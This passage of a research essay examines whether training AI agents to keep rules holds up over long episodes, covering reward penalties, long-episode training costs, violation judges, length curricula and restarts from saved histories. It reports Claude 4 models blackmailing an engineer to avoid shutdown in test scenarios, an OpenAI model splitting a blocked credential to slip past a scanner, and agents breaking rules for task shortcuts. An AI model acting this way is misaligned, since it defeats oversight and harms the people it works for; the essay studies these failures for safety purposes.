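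The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. Shen trained one copy on task reward alone and another on the same reward minus a penalty for any violation:

$$R_{\text{safety}}(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda\, I(\tau), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole run, and $I(\tau)$ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise. As in the office agent's hypothetical training, the penalty has to be larger than the most extra task reward the agent could earn by breaking a rule.

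On request-allowance tasks, the original model broke the rules in 27% of runs. Training on task reward alone raised this to 75%, while training with the penalty lowered it to 8%. The model trained with the penalty still used a larger allowance in 94% of runs when it had one, so the penalty didn't make it overly cautious.

Shen then tested both copies on workflows that neither had trained on. The agent has to publish a piece of work along with a test report and an approval. Partway through, the owner changes the testing rule and then the terms of approval, so documents that were valid earlier no longer count. The table shows how often the agent finished the task without breaking a rule.

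| New workflow | Original model | Trained on task reward | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing evidence requirements | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| The same, plus changing permissions | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Approval itself creates new duties | Not reported | 27.1% | 62.5% |

Shen's headline result is a rise from 53.1% to 89.1%, but the 53.1% comes from a model that task-only training had made worse. The gain over the original model is 22 percentage points, which is still substantial for an unfamiliar kind of work. It falls to 14 points when permissions also change.

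Another test of transfer was less encouraging. Shen trained two copies of a model to repair and certify software, then tested them on allocating a limited budget. The original model and the copy trained with the penalty each broke a rule in 39 of 62 runs, while the copy trained on task reward alone broke one in 46. In this test, the penalty kept training from increasing the number of runs with a broken rule, but didn't reduce it below the original model's level.

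None of this can count as a test of length, because Shen gives no step counts. The appendix gives the size of the release tasks only in data batches (six, eight or ten). The new workflows resemble a long job in that the agent's obligations change while it works, but they may be no longer than the training tasks.

The remaining violations would also add up in a long job. After training with the penalty, the agent broke a rule in 7 of 64 runs of the first workflow, or 11%. If a job contained ten such workflows and the risk stayed constant, about 69% of jobs would include at least one violation, compared with about 98% for the original model.

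One published test could provide evidence about carry-over. The separate study of resumed tasks by Shen and colleagues included Qwen3.5-4B, the same model that Shen trained. Running the original and penalty-trained copies on that study's short and long histories would show whether the training helps equally on both. The evidence would be preliminary, because even the long histories are far shorter than the office agent's job.

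### The order of training

Developers who train agents on long tasks usually aim to improve capability, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out. A model might therefore learn to follow rules in short episodes and then train on long ones that reward only success. Shen's results suggest this could be risky. Training on task reward taught the model to take a profitable shortcut even though only a quarter of the training tasks offered one. After 128 updates, the model took the shortcut in 98% of test runs with a restricted request allowance.

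Adding the penalty afterwards helped only partly. Shen took a model that had already learned the shortcuts and continued its training in two ways. Without the penalty, it broke a rule in 44 of 48 runs on request-allowance tasks, and with the penalty, in 34 of 48. Starting with the penalty had worked far better, although that comparison used a different set of test tasks. (None of these experiments took a model that had first learned to comply and then trained it on task reward alone, so they don't show how quickly a good habit would disappear.)

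Anthropic's results were more favourable. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that improvements from their alignment training lasted through later reinforcement learning, and that the models' behaviour kept improving during it. But the reinforcement learning included environments meant to teach safe behaviour, so it isn't comparable to training on task success alone.

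### Training at the length of the test

Training can remove a decline in compliance over many turns, at least when the training dialogues are as long as the test dialogues. In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on 30-turn dialogues in which simulated users add, replace and withdraw instructions, or suspend them for a single reply. The models learn to list, before each reply, the instructions given so far and whether each one still applies. The reward depends on both this list and the reply.

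Yang tested the models on SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues' benchmark of long conversations. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost over 30 turns on a strict measure, which counts a reply as correct only if it follows every instruction in force.

| Model | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 3.0 |

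This result comes from training and testing at the same length. It shows that the decline isn't a fixed property of these models, but not that training on 30 turns would help at turn 300. SEQUOR's conversations run to turn 50, while Yang's curves stop at turn 30, so scoring the trained models on SEQUOR's last 20 turns would be an easy test of carry-over.

The effective training length may also be a little shorter than 30 turns. Each turn became a separate training example, and Yang's filters reduced the 17,800 examples to 12,900. Many of the rejected examples were too long for the context budget, and late turns are the most likely to exceed it.

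This training could plausibly work at greater lengths because writing the list puts every current rule right next to the reply, so the distance between a rule and its use stops growing. But the model can't copy its list from the previous turn, because its earlier reasoning is absent from the context, so it has to rebuild the list from the whole dialogue each time. At step 250, the office agent would still have to find the email rule far back in the context before listing it.

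The number of turns is also a poor measure of difficulty. On SysBench, another test of instruction following, the trained 4B model lost 12.6 points between the first turn and the fifth, five times what it lost over 30 turns of SEQUOR.

Like the procedure-following tasks, these dialogues give the model little incentive to break rules. At most, a user asks for something that a system instruction forbids. The model has no tools, and it has no unfinished task that breaking the rule would help it finish.

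### From giving advice to acting

Kutasov and colleagues studied whether training on chats carried over to agentic work, not whether it held over longer runs. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats without tools. In fictional scenarios where they worked as agents, the models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the chat training did not fully cover agentic work, and that the models fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about how an AI in such a story would behave.

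Researchers tried to close the gap by further training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaves well in scenarios like those in the tests. This lowered the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the model's values and reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of such examples, with about 85 million tokens, brought it down to about 1%.

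Training on three million tokens of ordinary chats worked equally well. In these chats, the user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to act. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. A final step rewrote each response to match the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and without that step the rate was 19%.

An even simpler change to training also substantially reduced harmful behaviour in the agent scenarios. The researchers added tool descriptions to existing chat environments and made the system prompts more varied. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them.

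These results weaken the argument that safety training based on chats can't influence agents, because better chats succeeded where the original ones didn't do enough. These results are much weaker evidence about length, because the comparisons changed the training material and kept the test scenarios the same. Moving from a chat to an agent scenario probably adds some steps, but far fewer than moving from step 8 to step 250.

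In its assessment of long security runs, Anthropic found less biased reasoning in a model version trained on more alignment environments. The length of those runs makes this finding more relevant to long jobs than the blackmail scenarios are. But comparing model versions can't separate the effect of the number of environments from the effects of their content or length.

Training on agent tasks can also make a model better at judging other agents' long runs. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on its own failures in two sets of agent tasks, which made it better at classifying trajectories from an outside benchmark as safe or unsafe and at diagnosing what had gone wrong. But recognising a violation is easier than avoiding one. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models could usually state the rule they had just broken.

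### How directly each study answers the question

The studies appear below roughly in order of how much they reveal about the office agent.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Does breaking the rule help with the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkoussy and Perez | 3 to 8 tool calls | 2 to 50 required calls | Rarely |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed | "Longer rollouts", no length given | Yes, in the incidents |
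| *DIAL* | Single replies | Conversations of 10 turns | No |
| Shen | Resource tasks, no step counts | New workflows of 6 to 10 batches, no step counts | Yes |
| Yang | Dialogues of 30 turns | Conversations scored over 30 turns | Rarely |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice chats | Agent scenarios with tools | Yes |

Combining the first and fourth rows would give most of the missing experiment. Shen's tasks already include programs that detect violations, so the main addition would be versions of the tasks at different lengths.

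### Does transfer across situations imply transfer across length?

The best evidence of transfer concerns new situations, so it is tempting to assume that a priority which survives a change of task will also survive a longer run. That doesn't follow, even in a very simple model. Suppose the odds of a violation at a conflict point depend on the situation $s$ and the length of the history $\ell$, and that the two effects just multiply:

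$$\frac{h}{1-h} = u(s)\,v(\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the violation rate. A test that changes the situation but keeps the length fixed measures only $u$, not $v$.

Suppose a model breaks the rule at 10% of conflict points in short episodes, and broad training lowers this to 1%, including in situations the model has never seen. If a long history multiplies the odds of a violation by ten, the trained model will break the rule at about 9% of late conflict points, compared with 53% without the training. The training greatly reduces violations at every length, but the trained model's violation rate still rises ninefold over the run, so a developer who relied on the short test would badly underestimate the rate at step 250.

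Yang's results show that how well a model follows instructions at the start can be separate from how fast it declines. Before training, Qwen3-32B followed instructions best of the three models at the first scored turn (73.5%) and worst by turn 30. The training barely changed the models' ranking at the first scored turn, but it removed most of the decline.

Trained skills can also help more in long runs than in short ones. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents improved mainly at carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, while their individual actions weren't consistently better. When the agents were allowed fewer interactions, their advantage over the original model could shrink or reverse. The study measured task success, and rule-following may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a trained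 behaviour holds equally in runs of every length.

There is more reason to expect transfer if late failures happen because the situation is unfamiliar. A long history of blocked routes and impatient messages could be another gap of the kind Kutasov and colleagues describe. Training that teaches reasons should then help late in a run, in the same way that training on advice chats helped in agent scenarios, even if the model has never seen a run that long.

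The result with unused tools can support either answer. A change unrelated to the user's request made a large difference, which suggests that trained behaviour can depend on superficial features of the context. Length could easily be another such feature. On the other hand, the remedy took few resources and didn't require realistic agent tasks.

Broad training in giving good reasons could plausibly stop the office agent from persuading itself, at step 250 as well as at step 8, that a two-line email to the supplier does no harm. It would help much less if the agent no longer recalled the rule.

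## Why is training on long episodes expensive?

Training the office agent on 300-step jobs is the obvious way to make it keep its email rule at step 250. A 300-step episode has 30 times as many steps as a ten-step scenario, but it can cost far more than 30 times as much to train on. Each step needs more computation because the context is longer, and episodes that last for hours leave processors idle. A single score after 300 steps also gives little information about which actions contributed to it.

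### Computation

At 500 tokens per step, the 300-step job adds 30 times as much text as a ten-step scenario, but the program resends the whole context at every step. With $s$ new tokens per step and $H$ steps, a model that processed everything afresh each time would handle

$$s + 2s + \dots + Hs = \frac{sH(H+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. That comes to 27,500 for the short episode and about 22.6 million for the long one, some 820 times as many.

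Software normally avoids this rereading by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. *PEARL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the standard optimisations. The model then processes each token once, but attention still compares every new token with all the earlier ones. The number of comparisons is about half the square of the episode's length in tokens, which is 12.5 million for the short episode and 11.25 billion, or 900 times as many, for the long one.

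Total computation grows by less than that, because the rest of the work on each token doesn't depend on the length of the context. Suppose attention takes as much computation as everything else combined for a token with 30,000 others before it. The long episode then needs about 97 times as much computation as the short one.

Compaction with a 5,000-token summary every 50,000 tokens also limits the growth in attention computation to about 370 times instead of 900, including the computation for writing the summaries. Changing the model's design can also reduce computation. In *Pacemaker*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a 124-billion-parameter model in which some layers keep a fixed-size record of earlier text, so the computation per token in those layers stays constant.

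But compaction splits one episode into several training sequences, because each summary starts a new context. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains coding agents on such episodes, using at most five sequences from each. In tests, this limit produced the same training scores as using every sequence and cut the processing time for updates by about 25%. Using only the main sequence lowered the scores. When an episode has more than five sequences, the program ranks those that advance the agent's task above those in which the agent writes a summary. That makes sense for improving coding, but a developer who wants summaries to preserve rules would need to keep the summary-writing sequences.

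Training also takes less computation if the agent sees less of its history. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, trained web-browsing agents that saw all their past actions but only the last three pages, because a full history quickly filled the context. An agent trained this way gets less practice at finding a rule in a long context, a skill the office agent needs.

### Hours of real time

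Time doesn't grow in proportion to computation, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. In a stretch of coding work measured by Zhu and colleagues, reading accounted for 97% of the tokens but 26% of the time, so each token the model wrote took about 80 times as long as each one it read. In *Libra*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that when answers to mathematics problems grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, the time to generate them rose 95-fold, from 30 seconds to 2,850, while the time to update the model rose only 3.9-fold.

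Tools also add delays. Tian and Yang (2026) point out in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* that actions such as loading data or training a small model take widely varying amounts of time. A simulated colleague can reply to the office agent instantly, but a coding agent has to wait for its tests to run.

Wang and colleagues report in *QwenGyre* that a training episode can take hours, include hundreds of exchanges between the model and its environment, and process around a million tokens. When a 122-billion-parameter model was trained to build software from written descriptions, its episodes averaged 1.93 hours. For Alibaba's flagship model, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, episodes were run in groups of 16, and 61% of the groups took at least four hours to finish.

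The flagship's 48 updates, each using about 500 episodes, took 75 hours and raised its score on the task from 52.5% to 58.5%. A large developer can therefore train on long episodes, at least when the aim is better software.

Other developers may already train on longer episodes without saying so. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, said reinforcement learning would maybe cover "a week or a month at most". Shah was speaking personally and guessing at a limit.

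### Waiting for the slowest episode

Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so they can't use any of the attempts until the last one finishes. Qu and colleagues recorded one group of eight episodes in which seven finished within 148 seconds and the eighth took 470. *Heddle* (2026) reports a similar spread for a coding agent, where the slowest episode took more than four times as long as the median. Delays can come from the practice environment as well as from the model's writing. *RollArt* (2025) found that resetting the environment, or carrying out an action in it, was occasionally slow enough to hold up a whole batch.

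Generating episodes therefore takes much of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites earlier estimates of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, though its own measurements gave 49% and 58%. The share tends to rise with length. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 84% to 91% when answers were limited to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Those figures are for models that write a single long answer. For a coding agent, Zhu and colleagues measured 82%, even with four times as many processors generating episodes as updating the model.

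Buying more processors has limited benefits, because each step in an episode has to wait for the one before. When Zhu and colleagues used 50% more processors to generate episodes, generation time fell by only 10%. They estimate that even with unlimited processors, generation would take 216 seconds per round, compared with 164 for the update. Developers still spend heavily on generation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system that used up to 8,576 processors for running the model and 1,920 for training it, and handled more than 80 million episodes.

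A developer can reduce the waiting by starting new episodes before the slow ones finish. But the model may then be updated several times before a slow episode is ready, so the episode shows how an older version behaved. The longer the episodes, the harder it is to avoid both idle processors and outdated data.

Time limits are another option. In *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), agents had to reproduce a research paper, which can take more than 12 hours. The researchers considered training on complete attempts infeasible, so they stopped episodes after a few hours. For rule-following, this could remove the most useful part of the episode. If the time limit falls at step 150, the agent never reaches a conflict that would arise at step 250. Agents that get stuck also tend to be slow, so a time limit may cut off the episodes with the most goal pressure.

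### One score for 300 actions

The basic policy gradient applies one final score to every action in an episode. If one action breaks a rule in a ten-step episode, the penalty also falls on the nine others. In a 300-step episode, it also falls on 299 others, most of which were probably fine. *SERO* (2026) describes this as a general difficulty in long tasks where the reward comes late or rarely.

The misplaced blame averages out over enough episodes, but longer episodes need more averaging. If the scores vary as much as before and every step adds a similar amount of noise, estimating the effect of one action equally well takes about 30 times as many 300-step episodes as ten-step ones. Each is also 30 times as long, so the agent has to take 900 times as many steps. (This is a pessimistic comparison, because a long episode may contain several conflict points to learn from.)

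One remedy is a critic, a second model that estimates the final score from the context at each point. If its estimate drops just after the agent emails a supplier, the training procedure can attribute more of a low final score to that action. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic with one episode per task, which also avoids waiting for a group of episodes to finish. But a critic must be trained on enough violations, and the penalties that follow, before it can predict how a violation affects the score.

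Compaction makes it harder to assign blame. Li and colleagues note that if the software treats each stretch between compactions as if it ended with the final score, early actions look closer to the outcome than they were and get too much credit. To correct for this, their method gives a stretch less weight the more the agent wrote after it. But an early action can be the real cause of a rule violation. Suppose the summary written after step 190 omits the email rule, and the agent emails the supplier at step 250. The summary is the main cause of the violation, but the correction reduces its share of the penalty.

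### Too few violations to learn from

Training that compares episodes within a group needs at least one violation in the group to show the difference between keeping the rule and breaking it. If a share $p$ of episodes contains a violation, the chance that a group of $G$ independent episodes contains at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

With $p$ at 3% and eight episodes per group, about 22% of groups contain at least one episode that breaks the rule. In the other 78%, every episode follows the rule, so any differences in score come from the task. Training on those groups may improve the agent at the task, but it provides no direct training signal about the rule.

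A group with one violation does provide a strong training signal. If the penalty is 2 points and the scores are otherwise equal, the episode with the violation falls 1.75 points below the group average and the other seven are 0.25 above it. Larger groups are more likely to contain a violation (39% with 16 episodes, as in *QwenGyre*), but the wait for the slowest episode also tends to be longer.

As the agent improves, it breaks rules less often, so training has fewer violations to correct. At a violation rate of 0.3% per episode, only 2.4% of groups of eight episodes contain a violation. Because violations are so rare, an unsafe model can also pass a short test.

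This matters because episodes take a long time to run. To see 100 violations at a rate of 3%, a developer needs about 3,300 episodes. At the 1.93-hour average in *QwenGyre*, that is about 6,400 hours of running time, though many episodes can run at once. At a violation rate of 0.3%, it is about 64,000 hours.

To produce one example of behaviour at step 250, the agent has to complete 249 steps first, and it will usually follow the rule at step 250, leaving no violation to correct. This is true even though a 300-step episode will usually contain more violations in total than a ten-step one.

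### Judging what happened

Training can penalise a violation only if something detects it. A few lines of code can check the email rule over 300 steps almost as easily as over ten. Rules that need judgement are harder to check, such as the one against sharing confidential details with people who don't need them. The office agent might copy prices into a spreadsheet at step 40 and put that spreadsheet in a widely shared folder at step 210, and either action could be acceptable by itself.

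OpenAI reports that when a scanner blocked its long-running model from using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together while the program was running. OpenAI concludes that a monitor has to consider the purpose of a whole sequence of actions.

Checking only the final result can miss such violations completely. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that didn't change the final reply, a judge model given only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs equally often. When given every step and told to check each one, it separated the faulty runs from the fault-free ones perfectly.

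Real runs are harder to judge than these simulated ones. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a judge model with the full transcript missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that rule-based checks caught in more than 2,000 runs. Its explanations sometimes excused the agent's behavior, and giving it the complete system logs didn't help. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) similarly found that judges overlook small policy violations in long texts.

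When violations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can misdirect many of the penalties. Suppose a judge catches 56% of violations, roughly the rate in *Claw-Eval*, and wrongly flags 2% of clean episodes. If 3% of episodes contain a violation, more than half of the penalties will fall on episodes that followed every rule.

Judging can take fairly little compute. Chen and colleagues call it "comparatively lightweight" next to generating episodes and updating the model, since a judge mostly reads. But it can still cause delays. In *KLong*, the time limit made most episodes end together, so requests to the judge piled up while the processors that generated episodes sat idle. Liu and colleagues also replaced the benchmark's official judge with an open model, partly to save money.

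A judge that identified the step where the agent broke the rule could ease the problem of one score for 300 actions, because the developer could apply the penalty at that step. But judges get worse at this as runs get longer. *DeFA* (2026) tested methods for finding the step that caused a run to fail. The best method picked the right step 46% of the time in runs of 11 to 32 steps, but only 17% of the time in runs of 33 to 130. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked judges only to choose the better of two runs, and their accuracy still fell sharply on long runs, the longest of which had 64 turns.

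## Would a curriculum of increasing length, or a cheaper substitute, help?

A developer who can't afford to train the office agent on 300-step jobs from the start could use a length curriculum, which begins with ten-step episodes and lengthens them as the agent improves. This saves compute while the agent is still too weak to make good use of long episodes. Substitutes that take less compute give the agent practice with some late-run conditions but skip most of the steps that normally lead up to them.

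### How the schedules work

Let $H_t$ be the horizon after $t$ training updates. A linear schedule adds $\delta$ steps at every update until it reaches a maximum:

$$H_t = \min(H_{\min} + \delta t,\; H_{\max})$$

A multiplicative schedule holds the horizon steady for a stage of $T$ updates, then moves to the next multiple of the starting horizon:

$$H_t = \min\big(H_{\min}\,(\lfloor t/T \rfloor + 1),\; H_{\max}\big)$$

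Despite its name, the multiplicative schedule raises the horizon by the same amount each time rather than doubling it. From a start of 10, it goes to 20, 30, 40 and so on. With $\delta = 1$ and $T = 10$, both schedules take the office agent's horizon from 10 steps to 300 in 290 updates.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen and colleagues trained web-browsing agents on two schedules that raised the horizon from 10 steps toward a maximum of 30. After ten rounds, adding one step per round gave a success rate of 29.5%, and adding ten gave 32.3%. By the published formula, the slower schedule had reached only 20 steps by then. The difference amounts to fewer than two of the 62 test tasks, so it is weak evidence for either schedule.

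Both schedules keep climbing to a preset maximum even if the extra steps have stopped helping. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, adjust the horizon to the agent's own results instead:

$$H_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,H_t + \alpha\,(L_{90} + \Delta)$$

Here $L_{90}$ is the length within which 90% of the last 100 successful episodes finished. The allowance $\Delta$ is ten extra steps, and $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the changes gradual. Upper and lower limits also apply. If the horizon is 15 and $L_{90}$ is 12, the next horizon is 15.7. If the horizon is 50 and $L_{90}$ is 20, the horizon falls to 48.

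### What growing horizons gained

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with growing and fixed horizons. The first two rows come from the web-browsing study, which used a 12-billion-parameter model, fixed horizons of 10 and 30 steps, and the multiplicative schedule. The other two come from Zhang and colleagues, who used a 7-billion-parameter model, fixed horizons of 15 and 50, and a linear schedule from 10 to 50. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and BFCL tests sequences of tool calls.

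| Test | Before training | Fixed short | Fixed long | Growing | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 55.8 | 59.1 | 45.2 | 64.8 | – |
| WebArena | 18.3 | 23.8 | 19.0 | 26.1 | – |
| AppWorld | 2.1 | 21.5 | 31.1 | 36.2 | 39.5 |
| BFCL | 30.1 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 69.1 | 71.6 |

In three of the four tests, training at the long horizon from the start worked worse than training at the short one. Web agents given 30 steps drifted into aimless exploration early in training, while those given 10 learned to stop too soon. But a growing horizon doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues' schedule, based on the multiplicative one, scored 55.8% on BFCL, below both fixed horizons.

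In KLong, Liu and colleagues gradually raised the time limit instead of the number of steps. The agent scored 55.9% at reproducing research papers after imitation training, then 57.3%, 58.7% and 62.6% after reinforcement learning with limits of two, four and six hours. They didn't compare this with training at six hours from the start, so the gain may come from more training or longer episodes rather than from the gradual increase.

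*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raised a research agent's limit during training from 25 rounds of tool use to 50 and then 75. On one benchmark, the agent scored 42.3% when allowed 75 rounds at test time and 35.7% when allowed 50. The smaller early limit saved time, because generating the episodes for an update took an average of 14.8 minutes at first and 25.3 minutes later.

A comparison run that allowed 75 rounds from the start did no better than the main run early on, and then got worse. But it appears to have kept learning from a stronger "teacher" model, which the main run stopped doing after five updates. A 25-round run that kept its teacher for ten updates also declined, so longer use of the teacher may have caused the drop. Episodes in the last five updates averaged only 22 tool calls, well below the 75-round limit.

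Training on longer material can have side effects that matter for rule adherence. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) had agents imitate the first part of a stronger model's runs. Agents that learned from 12,000 tokens per run solved 29 tasks on average, while those that learned from 16,000 solved 26. Training on long stretches also made agents persist for too long. In Lee and colleagues' tests, greater persistence doubled the violation rate.

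### Why a curriculum can save so many attempts

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, offer a mathematical reason to start short. They consider a task with $H$ dependent steps, where the model scores 1 only if it gets every step right. If $q_k$ is the chance of getting step $k$ right after a perfect start, the chance of success is

$$s_H = q_1 q_2 \cdots q_H$$

When success is very rare, nearly every attempt scores 0, so there are almost no successes to compare with the failures. The number of attempts needed for a useful update is roughly proportional to $1/s_H$, which grows exponentially with $H$. With a 50% chance of success at each step, an average of one in 1,024 attempts succeeds on a ten-step task, and about one in a million on a twenty-step task.

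A curriculum trains step $k$ only after the model has mastered the earlier steps, so most attempts reach step $k$ without a mistake. If the model moves on when its error rate at the current step falls to $\epsilon$, each update needs about $1/\epsilon$ attempts. Completing all $H$ steps with success rate $c$ requires $\epsilon \approx -\ln(c)/H$, so the attempts needed per update grow only linearly with $H$.

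In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model solved chains of school maths problems in which each answer fed into the next. Before training, it solved 3.6% of five-problem chains. A curriculum of increasing length raised this to 9.8%. With the same amount of computation, training only on five-problem chains gave 1.5%. Training only on single problems gave 3.9%, so practice on the shortest tasks barely carried over to the longer ones.

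The theorem can't settle whether rule-following carries over to longer episodes, because it partly assumes the answer. It splits the skill needed at each step into a general part and a part specific to that depth, and assumes that training at shorter depths never changes the specific part. For the office agent, this would mean that the skill specific to step 250 can be learned only by practicing at step 250.

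### Clean runs are not rare

The theorem addresses a shortage of successful runs, but an agent that already keeps its rule fairly reliably doesn't have that shortage. If the agent keeps its rule at 99.9% of conflict points, 74% of runs with 300 conflict points have no violations. At 99% adherence, about 5% of runs have none, and at 95%, only about one in five million. The case for a curriculum is therefore strong for an agent that often breaks rules, and it weakens as the agent improves.

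At 99.9% adherence per conflict point, the developer is short of violations instead. Only 8% of groups of eight episodes contain a violation when each episode has ten conflict points, compared with 91% when each has 300. Starting with short episodes would therefore give the developer many groups with no violation to learn from. Long episodes aren't more efficient, though, because they contain 30 times as many conflict points and yield about the same number of violations per point. By the near-mastery estimate in *h1*, learning about one particular conflict point with a 0.1% violation rate takes on the order of 1,000 attempts, and a curriculum doesn't reduce that.

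Motwani and colleagues also prove that scoring each step separately gives about the same saving as a curriculum. Step-by-step scoring is easy for the email rule but harder for rules that need judgement.

A curriculum could still help the agent learn the job if a high score requires finishing the job as well as keeping the rule, because an agent that rarely completes 300 steps will produce few examples of doing both. But the early stages could favour shortcuts. In the setup that Zhang and colleagues describe, an episode that reaches its step limit unfinished scores 0. If asking the purchasing department and waiting for an answer takes six steps, and emailing the supplier takes two, a tight limit can cut off an agent that keeps the rule but not one that breaks it. The penalty for a violation therefore has to be in place from the first stage.

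### Curricula aimed at rules

No published length curriculum appears to target rule adherence under pressure, and those described so far aim at task success. One web agent trained on a growing horizon noticed that a code repository dated from 2021 when the task required 2022, but submitted it anyway. *Long-MDR* includes a rule of sorts, since an episode scores zero if the agent makes two tool calls in the same round, but it doesn't report how often agents broke that rule.

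The most similar work is *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which splits a question into parts that the user reveals over several turns. The number of parts increases by one whenever the average reward reaches a set fraction of its level on undivided questions. Some questions have no answer, and the model earns a reward for abstaining. Abstaining resembles the office agent's reporting that a date is missing, but here no rule gives the model a reason to do otherwise.

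*DeliveryGym* (2026), a simulator of delivery work, tests an adaptive curriculum and the effect of rewards on constraint handling separately. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) first trains a model to follow checkable instructions, such as length and format requirements, then trains it on long contexts with a reward that depends only on the answer. Shen's experiments with tempting shortcuts suggest that this order could weaken rule adherence, because the second stage doesn't reward it.

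A curriculum for rules would also need a different signal for when to lengthen episodes. The adaptive schedule follows the length of successful episodes. An agent that learned the shortcut of emailing suppliers would finish sooner, so the schedule would shorten the horizon. On AppWorld, fixed horizons between 30 and 60 steps all produced about the same success, so a schedule based on success might settle in that range even if adherence was still falling at step 250.

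The violation rate is the obvious signal, but measuring it takes a lot of data. For 95% of runs with 300 conflict points to have no violations, the rate per conflict point has to be below about 0.017%. By the rule of three, confirming that at any one stage takes about 17,500 conflict points without a violation.

### Starting from a saved late history

A developer can also skip the early steps. The program saves a long run up to step 240, restores it, and lets the current model continue for ten or twenty steps. If $m$ is the last saved step and $n$ the number of new ones, the basic policy gradient becomes

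$$\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=m+1}^{m+n}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

The context $c_t$ contains the whole saved history, but the old actions are masked so that only the new ones affect the update. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this kind of masking for coding agents, because otherwise the update would credit or blame old actions for a new outcome.

*MiRL* (2026) comes closest to using late starts to improve conduct. It trains agents that work in a command-line terminal, and starts each group of attempts from a point where the agent had misbehaved, because waiting for the same misbehaviour to recur in fresh runs would take far more computation. It rebuilds the computer's state by rerunning every saved command in a fresh environment, and keeps the history only if every output matches exactly. In an office setting, that test would reject any history in which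 a clock reading or a live colleague's reply changed on the rerun, so a simulated office is easier to use.

This approach deals well with the shortage of violations. Suppose the office agent breaks its rule in 3% of long runs, and 30% of new attempts started from those runs' saved histories break it again. A group of eight such attempts contains at least one violation 94% of the time, compared with 22% for eight fresh runs. Each attempt generates ten or twenty steps instead of 250, and all eight share one history. The update still has to process about 120,000 tokens of context, so computation falls less than waiting time.

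*Thinking Seeds* (2026) notes that what policy-gradient training can learn depends on the situations it starts from, so its method restarts a reasoning model from the model's own earlier attempts. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) begins near the end of successful reference runs, moves the starting point backward, and then adds situations that the agent reached by itself. Those added situations are probably more useful for rule adherence, because a successful reference run may contain few blocked routes and none of the agent's own doubtful decisions.

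Masking also leaves earlier mistakes uncorrected. If the agent recorded a supplier as a colleague at step 45, a restart from step 240 can teach it to check before sending an email but not to record the contact properly. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) trains on the saved actions as well as the new ones. That makes sense when the saved actions come from a capable teacher, but it could reinforce any rule breach they contain. Nobody appears to have tested restarts from late in a trajectory on stated rules that conflict with the task.

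### Padding a short conflict

Padding takes even less compute, because the model only has to read the added text, not write it. The developer takes a ten-step scenario and inserts 120,000 tokens of unrelated office work between the rule and the conflict.

*DIAL*, the add-on for style instructions, includes a small test of padding. The researchers placed one to four unrelated conversation turns, of 200 to 700 tokens each, before half of the training requests. In ten-turn conversations, the padded version scored between 1.33 and 1.49 out of 2 throughout, while the original fell to 0.75 by turn 10. The benefit lasted for more turns than the training had included.

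The same padding failed for a comparison model that read its instruction as a line of text. When that line appeared only in the first turn, the model lost the instruction from turn 2 onward and scored 0.12 by turn 10. One likely reason is that the padding came before the request, so the instruction was still close to the reply. The office agent also reads its rule as text, so its padding should go between the rule and the conflict.

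Even well-placed padding mainly trains the agent to use a rule that appeared much earlier. It doesn't add blocked routes, a record of doubtful decisions or summaries. The agent might also learn to recognise where the filler ends and the real task begins. Using ordinary work from the same simulated office as filler would make that harder than using encyclopedia articles.

### Splitting a long run

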